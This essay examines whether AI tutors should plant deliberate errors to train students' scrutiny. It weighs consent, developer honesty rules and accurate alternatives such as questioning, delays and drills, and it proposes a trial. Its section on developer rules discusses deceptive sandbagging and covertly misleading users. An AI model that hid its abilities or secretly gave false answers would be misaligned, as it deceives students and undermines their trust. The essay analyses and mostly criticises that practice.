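People accept falsehoods of this kind in games. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz describes a strict personal code against lying that still allows false statements when everyone has agreed to them, as in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and break them. The code also allows a brief, harmless falsehood for a joke, but "the loop has to close within at most a few minutes".

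The comparison with games is imperfect because a Diplomacy player doesn't need to believe anything the other players say, while a student must believe most of what her tutor says to learn the subject from it. She agreed that the tutor might make errors, but she doesn't know that answer 18, say, is one of them. If she copies it into her notes, she has been misled, however clear the rules were. The standard catch rate in these exercises is well below 100%, so the tutor's makers know in advance that some students will believe some of the errors.

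A placebo-controlled drug trial is a closer comparison. The patients know that some of the pills are dummies, but not whether theirs are. Most people don't think the doctors are lying to them, even though a patient may take a dummy pill for months and believe it's a drug. This is acceptable because the patients agreed to it beforehand, they can leave, and nobody gives them a dummy pill in place of a treatment they urgently need. Planted errors can be acceptable on the same terms, but telling users to expect them isn't enough on its own.

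The standard chatbot warning, "This tutor can make mistakes," wouldn't tell users that the errors are planted. The warning is true, but readers will assume that the mistakes are accidents the makers are trying to prevent.

### Who has agreed to what?

A student can agree to planted errors only if she knows that they are deliberate, roughly how common they are and when she will find out about them. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to inform her. She also needs a real alternative. In a compulsory course where her grade depends on using the tutor, clicking "I agree" doesn't mean much unless she can choose an accurate version without losing marks.

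There is little evidence that planted errors improve students' unaided performance. A designer who argues that students would agree if they understood how much they stood to gain is therefore guessing about both the benefit and the students' answer.

Children depend more on the adults who set the exercise, and many will trust a tutor because their school gave it to them. A parent can consent for a child, but the exercise is only a game if the child understands it as one. A seven-year-old might understand "this robot gets things wrong, can you catch it?" but not a warning about error rates. The children in the workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues were given neither explanation. For children, the errors should come from a character who is obviously playing, and an adult should go through them before the lesson ends.

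**Some people will never see the notice.** A pupil may join the class late or use a brother's account. A friend may copy a wrong answer from a student who agreed to the exercise but missed the error. A message on the opening page, like the one in Tokyo, doesn't reach them. Bo and colleagues put their reminder inside each reply, so it would usually be copied along with the answer. A designer could also confine planted errors to clearly marked rounds and make the tutor as accurate as possible everywhere else, so that a latecomer who asked an ordinary question would get an honest answer.

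High-stakes questions need to stay outside the exercise. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional suggestions from GPT-4o. In half of the design, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions. The physicians who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all of the participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. If trained doctors can't reliably filter out planted errors about medicine, a chemistry student shouldn't have to do so when she asks which cleaning products are safe to mix.

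Switching the errors off for medicine and law isn't enough. A wrong answer to a nursing student's practice question about a dose may be harmless in class but dangerous if she uses it on a ward an hour later, and the tutor can't determine which use she intends. Marked rounds also help here, because the designer can choose the questions in advance and leave out any whose wrong answers could hurt someone.

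A notice may not protect the school or company either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website. Air Canada hadn't planned that error, and an organisation that planted one would presumably find it even harder to blame the user for not checking.

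### What the developers' rules allow

Someone who builds a tutor on a commercial model also has to follow the developer's rules for how the model should behave. Anthropic sets out its rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* defines deception as trying to create a false belief that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Under this definition, a planted error that a student has knowingly agreed to isn't deception.

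Askell and Carlsmith also exempt "performative" assertions, which "both speakers know to not be a direct expression of one's first-person views". A devil's advocate clearly qualifies. A planted error fits less well, because the student doesn't know which of the tutor's statements is performative. But they add that Claude can play a role or lie to a user who asks it to without breaking its honesty rules, so it can give a student a solution with one hidden mistake if the student asks for one.

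A school or company that builds a product on Claude has less freedom than the student. It can give Claude a persona and restrict its topics, but it can't tell Claude to "provide false information that could deceive the user". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* also quotes a passage under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than you can).

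These rules seem to sort the designs as follows:

| Design | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks for a solution with a hidden mistake | Yes | She asked for the falsehood |
| The tutor labels a solution as containing a mistake | Yes | It doesn't present the solution as true |
| A school runs marked rounds that students knowingly enter | Probably | They have consented, but the school gave the instruction |
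| A school plants errors behind a "can make mistakes" notice | No | Students haven't agreed to deliberate errors |
| A school tells the model to do worse and hide it | No | This is deceptive sandbagging |
| A school openly chooses a weaker model | Yes | The model still does its best |

The rules would also prohibit Claude itself from giving an exaggerated warning. Askell and Carlsmith rule out false impressions created through "technically true statements", and "I may get up to 40% of these wrong" is technically true of a tutor that gets 3% wrong.

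Anthropic shares the proponents' aim, since it asks Claude in the constitution to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but it doesn't allow Claude to do this by misleading people. There is some room for exceptions, because the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A tutor that knows the right answer and secretly gives a wrong one fails that test, but it would pass if it told the student "one of these six steps is wrong".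 Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which would support an open error-finding exercise.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August. A tutor that hides how good it is would be hard to reconcile with that section. Under OpenAI's December 2025 principles for users aged 13 to 17, the model should engage with them in a "respectful and transparent manner". A secretly flawed tutor for teenagers would go against that.

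OpenAI may give outside developers more freedom than it gives itself. Its *Model Spec* (2025), in a version since replaced, set out principles on transparency and customisation for OpenAI's own products and encouraged developers who build on its models to follow them too, "though we do not require it". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but a developer would need to check the current rules before relying on the quoted wording.

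Teachers can avoid most of these difficulties by planting the errors themselves. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a worksheet with a wrong step in it when a teacher asks for one, subject to the separate rules on harm. Claude tells the teacher where the mistake is, and the teacher decides what to tell the class.

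## Can an accurate AI make people think just as hard?

If questions, delays or drills can get students to think as hard as planted errors do, nobody needs to tell them anything false. This is probably the strongest objection to a deliberately flawed AI, because those methods would serve the same aim more honestly.

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that AI should act as a "provocateur". The user would write their own report, and the AI would criticise the draft, point out weak arguments and hidden assumptions, and ask whether the report is worth writing at all.

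In Sarkar's main example, a history professor asks the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replies that, by general consensus, Jefferson was complex and contradictory, a champion of liberty who owned hundreds of slaves. A student would learn more by asking whose consensus this is and which accounts it leaves out than by searching the answer for errors, since it has none. Planted errors could teach only part of critical thinking, because they give students no practice at asking such questions.

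Sarkar's proposal has a dosage problem too. Sarkar admits that constant criticism would frustrate users, and leaves open how many provocations an AI should make and how often. But a surplus question only wastes a student's time, while a surplus error may leave her believing something false. (Sarkar doesn't rule errors out, and suggests that a system error could prompt reflection if the software draws attention to it in the right way.)

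Chatbots don't reliably challenge people unless somebody designs them to. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate lessons between a teacher and a student who believed a bad argument. In 53% of the lessons, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student. The team then built a tutor that asks for evidence, questions assumptions and refutes bad arguments. Twenty people tried it and rated it above ordinary chatbots, but their ratings don't show whether they got better at spotting fallacies. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) found that 13 people justified their decisions better with a tool that critiqued their reasoning than with ChatGPT 5 Pro.

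### Questions in place of explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple version of this idea on 204 people, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people had no help, some got explanations from an AI that was always right, and others got the same kind of information as a question. A maths tutor that used questions this way would ask, "If 91 is odd, does it follow that 91 is prime?"

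In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. This is surprising, because anyone with the always-correct AI could have scored 100% by following it. People in that group must have sometimes overruled it, so questions may help partly because people resist being asked a question less than being told the answer. The questions also made people want more information before deciding.

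The reported gain is for flawed statements, though. A question is a hint that something may be wrong, and someone who became suspicious of every statement would catch more of the flawed ones without reasoning any better. The experiment also measured how well people judged statements with the AI's help, not what they could do later without it.

Questions may make people warier without misleading them about how good the AI is. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people trusted a decision aid less after it asked them questions about its suggestions (p = 0.032), but their estimate of its accuracy barely changed. They also found the system less complex, perhaps because the questions helped them see what to focus on. Planted errors, by contrast, make people warier by giving them a worse AI. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends that designers use questions like Danry's, but warns that measures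 against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on their own users.

Questions may also help people afterwards. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting gain in discernment overall. But over four weeks, people whose conversations included guided questions tended to be better at spotting fake news before the AI helped them (r = 0.46), while people whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (r = −0.31). These are correlations among about 48 people, and better reasoners may have had better conversations.

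### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to delay the AI's answer until people have had a chance to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove:

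| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, though they would still have done much better without the AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% with cognitive forcing compared with 72% without it. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

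This experiment also gives some evidence against planted errors. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and its mistakes were visible because it left out an ingredient that was on the plate. Yet people who saw its suggestions immediately rarely found the right ingredient when it was wrong. Changing when the suggestion appeared had an effect that the 25% error rate alone did not.

People found the forcing designs more complex but didn't like or trust them significantly less on average. Those who did best when the AI was wrong, though, tended to like and trust it less. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the designs, and they are presumably not the students teachers worry about most.

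### An AI that questions the user's reasoning

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), an AI examined people's own arguments. The 402 participants guessed whether houses had sold for less than $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or more than $200,000. They also chose the features that supported their guess, such as living area or kitchen quality.

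One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's prediction with its reasons, and a third saw evidence for and against each price range but no prediction. The fourth group discussed their reasoning with the AI, which never revealed its prediction. For example, the AI might ask how their confidence would change if they also considered the age of the house. It then showed them how its own confidence would change and what the sales data suggested, and let them revise their answer.

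The AI was right about 80% of the houses. These are the results for the two groups that differed most:

| | Saw the AI's prediction | Discussed their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 20% | 28% |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

For every 100 houses, the discussion group avoided two or three of the AI's errors but missed about six of its correct answers. Unsurprisingly, the group was not significantly more accurate than any other. At these rates, the discussion could improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time.

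The fall in over-reliance is also less impressive than it looks. People in the discussion group never saw the AI's predictions, so they could not have been resisting them, and anyone who guesses without seeing them will match some of the AI's mistakes by chance. The fall appeared only among people who knew something about property, were very familiar with AI or had a degree, so beginners might not benefit.

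Everyone who had the AI's help also judged five houses alone beforehand and five afterwards. Tian and colleagues found no significant effect on learning, although a modest gain would be hard to detect with so few questions.

Of the 102 people who compared the discussion with plain predictions, 75 preferred the predictions and 22 preferred the discussion. Some complained that the discussion gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves, while those who preferred it liked having to think first. So if a school replaced a flawed tutor with one that asks questions, students might still use the chatbots on their phones instead.

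Withholding the AI's recommendation doesn't reliably help either. In Tian's trial, people who saw evidence for and against each price range were more accurate than people who worked alone. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that a similar design didn't improve decisions.

Better explanations have more clearly improved how people perform without the AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict what a person would probably choose and explain why its own choice was different. A tutor in this style might tell a student, "You may think 91 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, but it is 7 × 13." In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw such explanations became better at deciding alone than those who saw ordinary ones,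 and were no less accurate while using the AI.

Like a good erroneous example, this kind of explanation shows a student a mistake she is likely to make. But the tutor never presents the mistake as true, so she can't end up believing it by failing to catch it.

### Correct answers can also do harm

An AI's accuracy may matter less than how easily students can get answers from it. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this with more than 200 chess-club students over 12 weeks, as Poulidis describes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge).

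All the students played training games against a chess program matched to their level. At critical moments, the software alerted them that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

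Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for students who had it. Those with the button played better during training but did worse when tested without help. The gap was still there weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The students knew the button was bad for them. One said using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Their use still rose from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Both strong and weak players overused it, though highly motivated students lost less.

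Students with the button also played 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to practice, this would explain about 15 points of the 34-point gap between the groups. The rest presumably came from thinking less during each game. The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within a student's reach. Students lost little by seeing a move that was trivial or far beyond them.

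The button gave good moves, so wrong answers can't explain the harm. Students already had a good reason not to press it and pressed it anyway, so having it sometimes suggest a blunder might not have deterred them either. Removing the button seems more dependable. Fudenberg and Levine's *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026) supports this with an economic model of a junior researcher, in which a tempting AI can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort.

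The group without the button is good evidence for the accurate alternative. The alert was true but left the student to find the move, much like a tutor that tells a student "one of these six steps is wrong". However, we can't tell from the trial how much the alerts helped, because both groups received them.

Chess players can also learn from a machine that gives them no answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes evidence that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. A year's gain is small, raising a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%. The computer was the opponent, so the player still had to find every move.

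### Drills, or errors that last a few seconds

Airport security uses a compromise between planting errors and telling people only the truth. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a drill. If it was, the officer examines the X-ray again without the false image. If not, staff inspect the bag itself. The software also tells officers when they miss a false image.

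In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a time before airport screening, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods in 1964. Drills are meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, which Wolfe found in his visual search experiments. Drills also give officers regular feedback, which real bombs would hardly ever provide.

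It's harder to show that drills make officers better at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million drills with 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more of the fake threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. So the drills measure a real skill, but good officers would do well on both tests even if the drills taught them nothing.

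Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, say that surprise drills at work improve detection, but their experiment tested something else. Schwaninger and Wales report that officers improved with a year of computer-based training, but that training didn't consist of surprise drills at work. Neither team compared officers who had drills with officers who didn't.

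Riz à Porta and colleagues studied whether officers catch some false threats just because they look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. This affected about one image in six. The team estimated that if it never happened, officers would miss 12.8% of the false threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a tutor could have the same problem. If its planted errors all had a recognisable style, students could learn to spot them without getting better at spotting an AI's natural errors.

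A tutoring drill could work much the same way. The tutor would give a wrong answer, wait for the student to accept or challenge it, and then immediately reveal and correct the error. If it did this in three of every 100 answers, a student who catches 30% of errors would miss about two and believe each for a few seconds. With the 80% accurate AI from the earlier example, she would miss 14 and might believe some of them until the exam.

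Three drills in 100 answers isn't much practice, however. Buser and colleagues found that they needed about 100 drills to measure one officer's skill with reasonable reliability. At this rate, a student would have to read more than 3,000 answers before their skill could be measured that well. A tutor would probably need more frequent drills than an airport does. It would also need a way to check challenged answers that aren't drills, as airports do with a hand search, because the student may have found a natural error.

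### What could planted errors still add?

A defender of planted errors can reply that questions from a tutor known to be right encourage students to defer to it. If the tutor asks "Are you sure about step 3?", the student can infer that step 3 is wrong without examining it. Tian and colleagues make a related criticism, that most questioning systems lead people along the AI's own line of reasoning.

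Designers can reduce this problem by having the tutor ask about correct steps as often as wrong ones, so that a question doesn't reveal a mistake. They can also have it ask about the AI's reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes software that asks people what an AI must have assumed when it proposed a step in a plan. Hints don't necessarily prevent learning, either. The chess alerts were hints, and the students who relied on them improved the most.

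A better argument for a flawed AI is that people who want to learn to catch an AI's errors need errors to practise on. None of the experiments with questions or delays tested whether people later became better at spotting mistakes made by a different AI. Danry's participants judged the logic of statements and the chess students learned chess, and someone could become excellent at both without learning to notice when a chatbot has invented a quotation.

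But students can practise on errors that nobody has hidden. A worksheet with a labelled wrong step teaches them how to check, though perhaps not when, because the label prompts them to look. Drills teach people when to check, since an airport officer, for example, never knows which bag contains a false threat. A designer who wants to leave errors uncorrected for longer than a drill does would have to show that the extra time helps. It might, since Dr. K's students wouldn't have searched their notes all weekend if he had revealed the answer within seconds.

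No study seems to have compared an accurate AI that questions people with one that plants errors. Tian and colleagues list nine ways to make people reflect on a decision with an AI, including devil's advocates and Socratic chatbots, but none involves planted errors. The nearest comparison is the fractions study in which corrective feedback worked as well as a mixture of correct and incorrect examples, but that study didn't test a tutor whose errors students had to find.

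## How could a designer choose an accuracy and test it?

A designer will find two ready-made numbers in the research, but neither shows how accurate a tutor should be. One is 70%, the reliability below which an automated aid supposedly does more harm than good. The other is 85%, the success rate at which people supposedly learn fastest.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working alone and people working with an imperfect aid. They usually scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance, and 0 otherwise. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

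Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which needed to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. They kept nine of the original 16 studies, added three, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

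Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without those two, there would be no threshold. The task also seems to matter more than a few percentage points of reliability. A 67% reliable aid improved performance on a visual search task by about three standard deviations, while a 64% reliable aid worsened drone operators' performance by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

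Rein and colleagues also found it hard to say how accurate the aviation software was. Its accuracy was above the 65% mark if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below it if they gave no such credit. Counting questions that nobody would get wrong can inflate a tutor's accuracy just as easily, so a designer has to choose the questions before choosing a percentage.

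The bigger problem is that these studies measured how well people performed while they had the aid, not what they could do afterwards. Even for a decision aid, 70% would only be the minimum accuracy at which the aid helps.

### The 85% rule

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) worked out how difficult practice should be for a learner who sorts things into two categories, such as dots drifting left or right. In their model, the learner perceives a signal of strength Δ plus random noise, and answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the signal. The error rate is *F*(−*β*Δ), where *β* is the learner's precision and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution.

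Learning means increasing *β*. A small increase reduces the error rate in proportion to Δ × *p*(*β*Δ), where *p*(*β*Δ) is the height of the bell curve at *β*Δ. The reduction is small on very easy tasks, because the learner already makes almost no errors, and on very hard ones, because a little more precision barely helps. It is largest when *β*Δ = 1, which gives an error rate of 15.87%. The learner should therefore be right about 85% of the time, and practice has to get harder as the learner improves to keep accuracy at that level.

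Wilson and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of two artificial neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots, but they didn't test any people. The best success rate falls to 82% or 75% if the noise follows a different distribution, and some kinds of learner have no best rate. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Wilson wouldn't go so far as to advise students to aim for a B average, because the work covered only simple tasks with a clear right answer.

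The 85% figure describes how often the learner, not the teacher, is right. The simulated learners received correct feedback after every attempt, and the result depends on that. A tutor that was wrong 15% of the time would make the feedback unreliable. A fully accurate tutor can follow the rule by choosing questions that a student gets right 85% of the time.

The rule fits better if the student's task is to judge whether each of the AI's answers is right or wrong. The designer would then adjust how subtle the errors are until the student judges 85% of the answers correctly. But the rule doesn't specify how many errors to plant. If the AI were 85% accurate, the student could reach the target by accepting every answer without reading it. A practice round in which half the answers were wrong would prevent that.

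### Accuracy against use

Rowe and Schuwirth (2026), in an essay published with *Research companion notes*, weigh a tutor's accuracy against how many students use it. They write about the training of doctors, nurses and other health professionals. Slightly simplified, their formula is

net benefit = *U* × [(1 − *E*) × *B* − *E* × *H*]

where *U* is the share of students who use the tutor, *E* is its error rate, *B* is the benefit of a right answer and *H* is the harm of a wrong one, both measured against learning without the tutor.

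They argue that an 88% accurate tutor used by 65% of students does more good than a 95% accurate resource used by 20%. Even if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the formula gives 0.49 for the tutor and 0.18 for the resource.

This argument supports tolerating errors in a popular tutor, not adding them. In the formula, making a tutor less accurate reduces its benefit unless more students use it as a result. The accurate resource in the comparison is something like a clinical reference that students rarely open, but a student in 2026 can have an accurate chatbot that is as convenient as a flawed one.

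The formula also treats accuracy and use as independent. In their notes, Rowe and Schuwirth call this "almost certainly wrong", because students probably lose interest when they notice errors.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this link with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

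| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Errors reduced use only modestly, as five times as many errors lowered the average bid by just over a fifth. The bids may also have been low because participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves and might have doubted that they could. Whether the AI failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. However, participants had no better AI to turn to and weren't trying to learn anything, so students might abandon a flawed tutor more readily.

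Rowe and Schuwirth recommend accuracy above 95% for safety-critical material such as drug doses, and consider 85% to 90% acceptable for explaining concepts. In their notes, they suggest deriving such thresholds from the ratio of benefit to harm. In the simplified formula, a tutor does more good than harm if its accuracy is above *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of a right answer and *H* is the harm of a wrong one. A 95% threshold is right if a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and a 90% threshold if it does nine times as much. These thresholds are again minimums. Nobody seems to have measured the ratios for a tutor.

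Their main example is also more optimistic than its inputs seem to justify. It assumes that 62% of pharmacology students' work is up to standard without AI, that 68% of students use an 87% accurate tutor, and that extra practice multiplies their mastery by 1.15. They project a gain of about nine percentage points. If only the students who use the tutor get the benefit of extra practice, that adds 6.3 points, and the errors that persist take away 1.8, leaving 4.5. With their pessimistic inputs, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.7 points instead of their gain of roughly four. (Correct guidance might add something beyond the extra practice, but the example doesn't put a separate figure on it.)

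Nobody planted errors in the physics trial by Weijers and colleagues, although it has been cited as one in which a tutor deliberately given misconceptions did students no harm.

### Illustration 1: using the tutor and checking it

Two invented examples can show what the right accuracy would depend on. In the first, a student wants to finish a problem in as little time as possible. Doing it alone takes *d* minutes. Checking the AI's answer takes *c* minutes and always exposes an error, after which she does the problem herself. An error that she doesn't catch costs her *L* minutes later. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, her options cost the following on average:

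| What she does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Works alone | *d* |
| Uses the AI and checks | *c* + (1 − *a*) × *d* |
| Copies the AI | (1 − *a*) × *L* |

Using the AI and checking is better than working alone if *a* is above *c*/*d*. It is better than copying if *a* is below 1 − *c*/(*L* − *d*). A designer who wants her to do both therefore needs an accuracy between these limits. If *d* is 5 and *L* is 25:

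| Time to check | Accuracy at which she uses the AI and checks |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% to 95% |
| 2 minutes | 40% to 90% |
| 3 minutes | 60% to 85% |
| 4 minutes | None |

When a check takes four minutes, the student works alone if the AI is less than 80% accurate and copies its answers if it is more accurate, so no error rate would get her to check.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and the tutor is 97% accurate, so the student copies its answers without checking. The designer could get her to check by reducing the tutor's accuracy below 90%. Cutting the time for a check to just under 36 seconds would also work, and the designer could perhaps do this by having the tutor show each step in a form she can test. A teacher could instead increase the penalty for uncaught errors, for example by taking off marks. If an uncaught error lost her the equivalent of 72 minutes instead of 25, she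 would check the 97% accurate tutor too.

She might also stop using the flawed tutor. Copying from a 97% accurate chatbot on her phone takes 0.75 minutes per problem on average, while using and checking the flawed tutor takes at least 2.5. A student who only wants to finish will choose the phone whatever the tutor's accuracy in the range, so only students who want to learn or have no alternative will use the flawed tutor.

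It is optimistic to assume that a check always exposes an error. If a two-minute check exposes only half of the errors, the range disappears, just as it did with four-minute checks. The people who learned statistics from a flawed chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors. For many beginners, checking may not save time at any accuracy.

### Illustration 2: disagreeing with the tutor

A designer may care more about making students question their own beliefs than about checking. Suppose a student is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and is right about 80% of the time when she is this sure. An AI whose mistakes are unrelated to hers then disagrees with her. How sure should she be now?

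If she believes that the AI is 75% accurate, she can think of 100 such questions. She is right on 80, and the AI wrongly disagrees on a quarter of those, which makes 20. She is wrong on the other 20, and the AI rightly disagrees on three-quarters of those, which makes 15. They disagree on 35 questions in total and she is right on 20 of them, so her confidence should fall to 57%. In general, it should fall to

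0.8 × (1 − *a*) / [0.8 × (1 − *a*) + 0.2 × *a*]

| Accuracy she believes the AI has | Her confidence after it disagrees |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 97% | 11% |

When a student and the AI disagree, she is most uncertain about who is right if the AI seems exactly as reliable as she is. She has less reason to work it out if the AI is much worse or much better than she is, because she can mostly ignore the first and should usually defer to the second.

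This may be the best case for an intermediate accuracy, but uncertainty is only useful if she acts on it. Over 100 questions, the 80% accurate AI would disagree with her 32 times and expose 16 of her 20 mistakes. The 97% accurate AI would disagree about 22 times and expose 19. If she investigates every disagreement, the 97% accurate AI shows her more of her mistakes and wastes less of her time. The result also depends on how accurate she thinks the AI is. If she believed the 80% accurate AI was 97% accurate, it would talk her out of right answers.

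Matching the AI's accuracy to the student's would make no sense for a complete beginner, because a student who is only guessing would get an AI that is no more accurate than guessing.

### Changing the dose as students improve

The right accuracy therefore depends on how much the student knows, how long a check takes, how many errors checking catches and how much harm the missed ones do. All of these can change during a course, so a single figure is unlikely to be right throughout.

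As a student gets better at a subject, she can solve problems and check answers faster. If both times in the first illustration halve, to two and a half minutes and one minute, the upper limit rises from 90% to about 96%. In the second illustration, the accuracy that creates the most doubt rises with her own. Both illustrations suggest the tutor should become more accurate as she improves.

But this would give the least accurate tutor to beginners, who tend to miss the most errors. It might be better to keep the tutor fully accurate until a student has learned a concept, and then plant a few obvious errors about it. The errors could become rarer and subtler as she gets better at catching them. Dr. K's lies also got subtler as his course went on, though not rarer.

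Wilson and colleagues describe staircasing, a method in which experimenters who study perception adjust a task's difficulty as people succeed or fail, commonly to keep them right about 80% to 85% of the time. A tutor could similarly make its next error subtler after a student catches one and more obvious after she misses one. It would also have to count the correct answers she rejects, or a student who rejected every answer would seem to be an expert.

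A tutor could also vary the kind of help it gives. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes software that uses data on earlier users to learn which type of AI assistance to offer in each situation. It can aim to help users decide accurately or learn about the task, and it uses different policies for people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't. A designer could add planted errors to the types of help it chooses from. If the software rarely chose them when aiming for learning, that would be evidence against planting errors at all.

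An adaptive tutor is a poor place to start, though. It would show stronger and weaker students different errors, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of ability. Designers should keep the accuracy levels fixed until somebody has shown that at least one of them works.

### The trial that nobody has run

No published study seems to have compared several levels of accuracy, including full accuracy, and then tested students without the AI after a delay. *When LLMs Hallucinate* came closest, comparing feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. But its learners took the final test immediately, and few schools would consider a tutor that is wrong half the time. A trial with about 63 learners per group can reliably detect only gaps of ten points or more, if scores vary as much as assumed below.

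Its published summary is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. It reports that the group whose feedback was always wrong found it the most useful, but also that usefulness declined as errors increased. A new trial should rely more on what students do than on what they think of the tutor.

Other projects have some of the parts such a test needs. Saarland University plans to vary a tutor's accuracy but has published no results. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors that used different models and reasoning settings, then tested them on new questions after an hour of tutoring. Those tutors probably differ in accuracy, but also in how well they explain things. In their notes, Rowe and Schuwirth propose what they call the definitive test, which compares a highly accurate AI that students must use with a moderately accurate one that they may use.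 Because this changes both the accuracy and whether use is compulsory, it couldn't separate their effects.

A better trial could have five groups, each receiving 100 answers from a tutor over several weeks:

| Tutor | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 0 |
| 95% accurate | 5 |
| 85% accurate | 15 |
| 70% accurate | 30 |
| Fully accurate, and questions students before answering | 0 |

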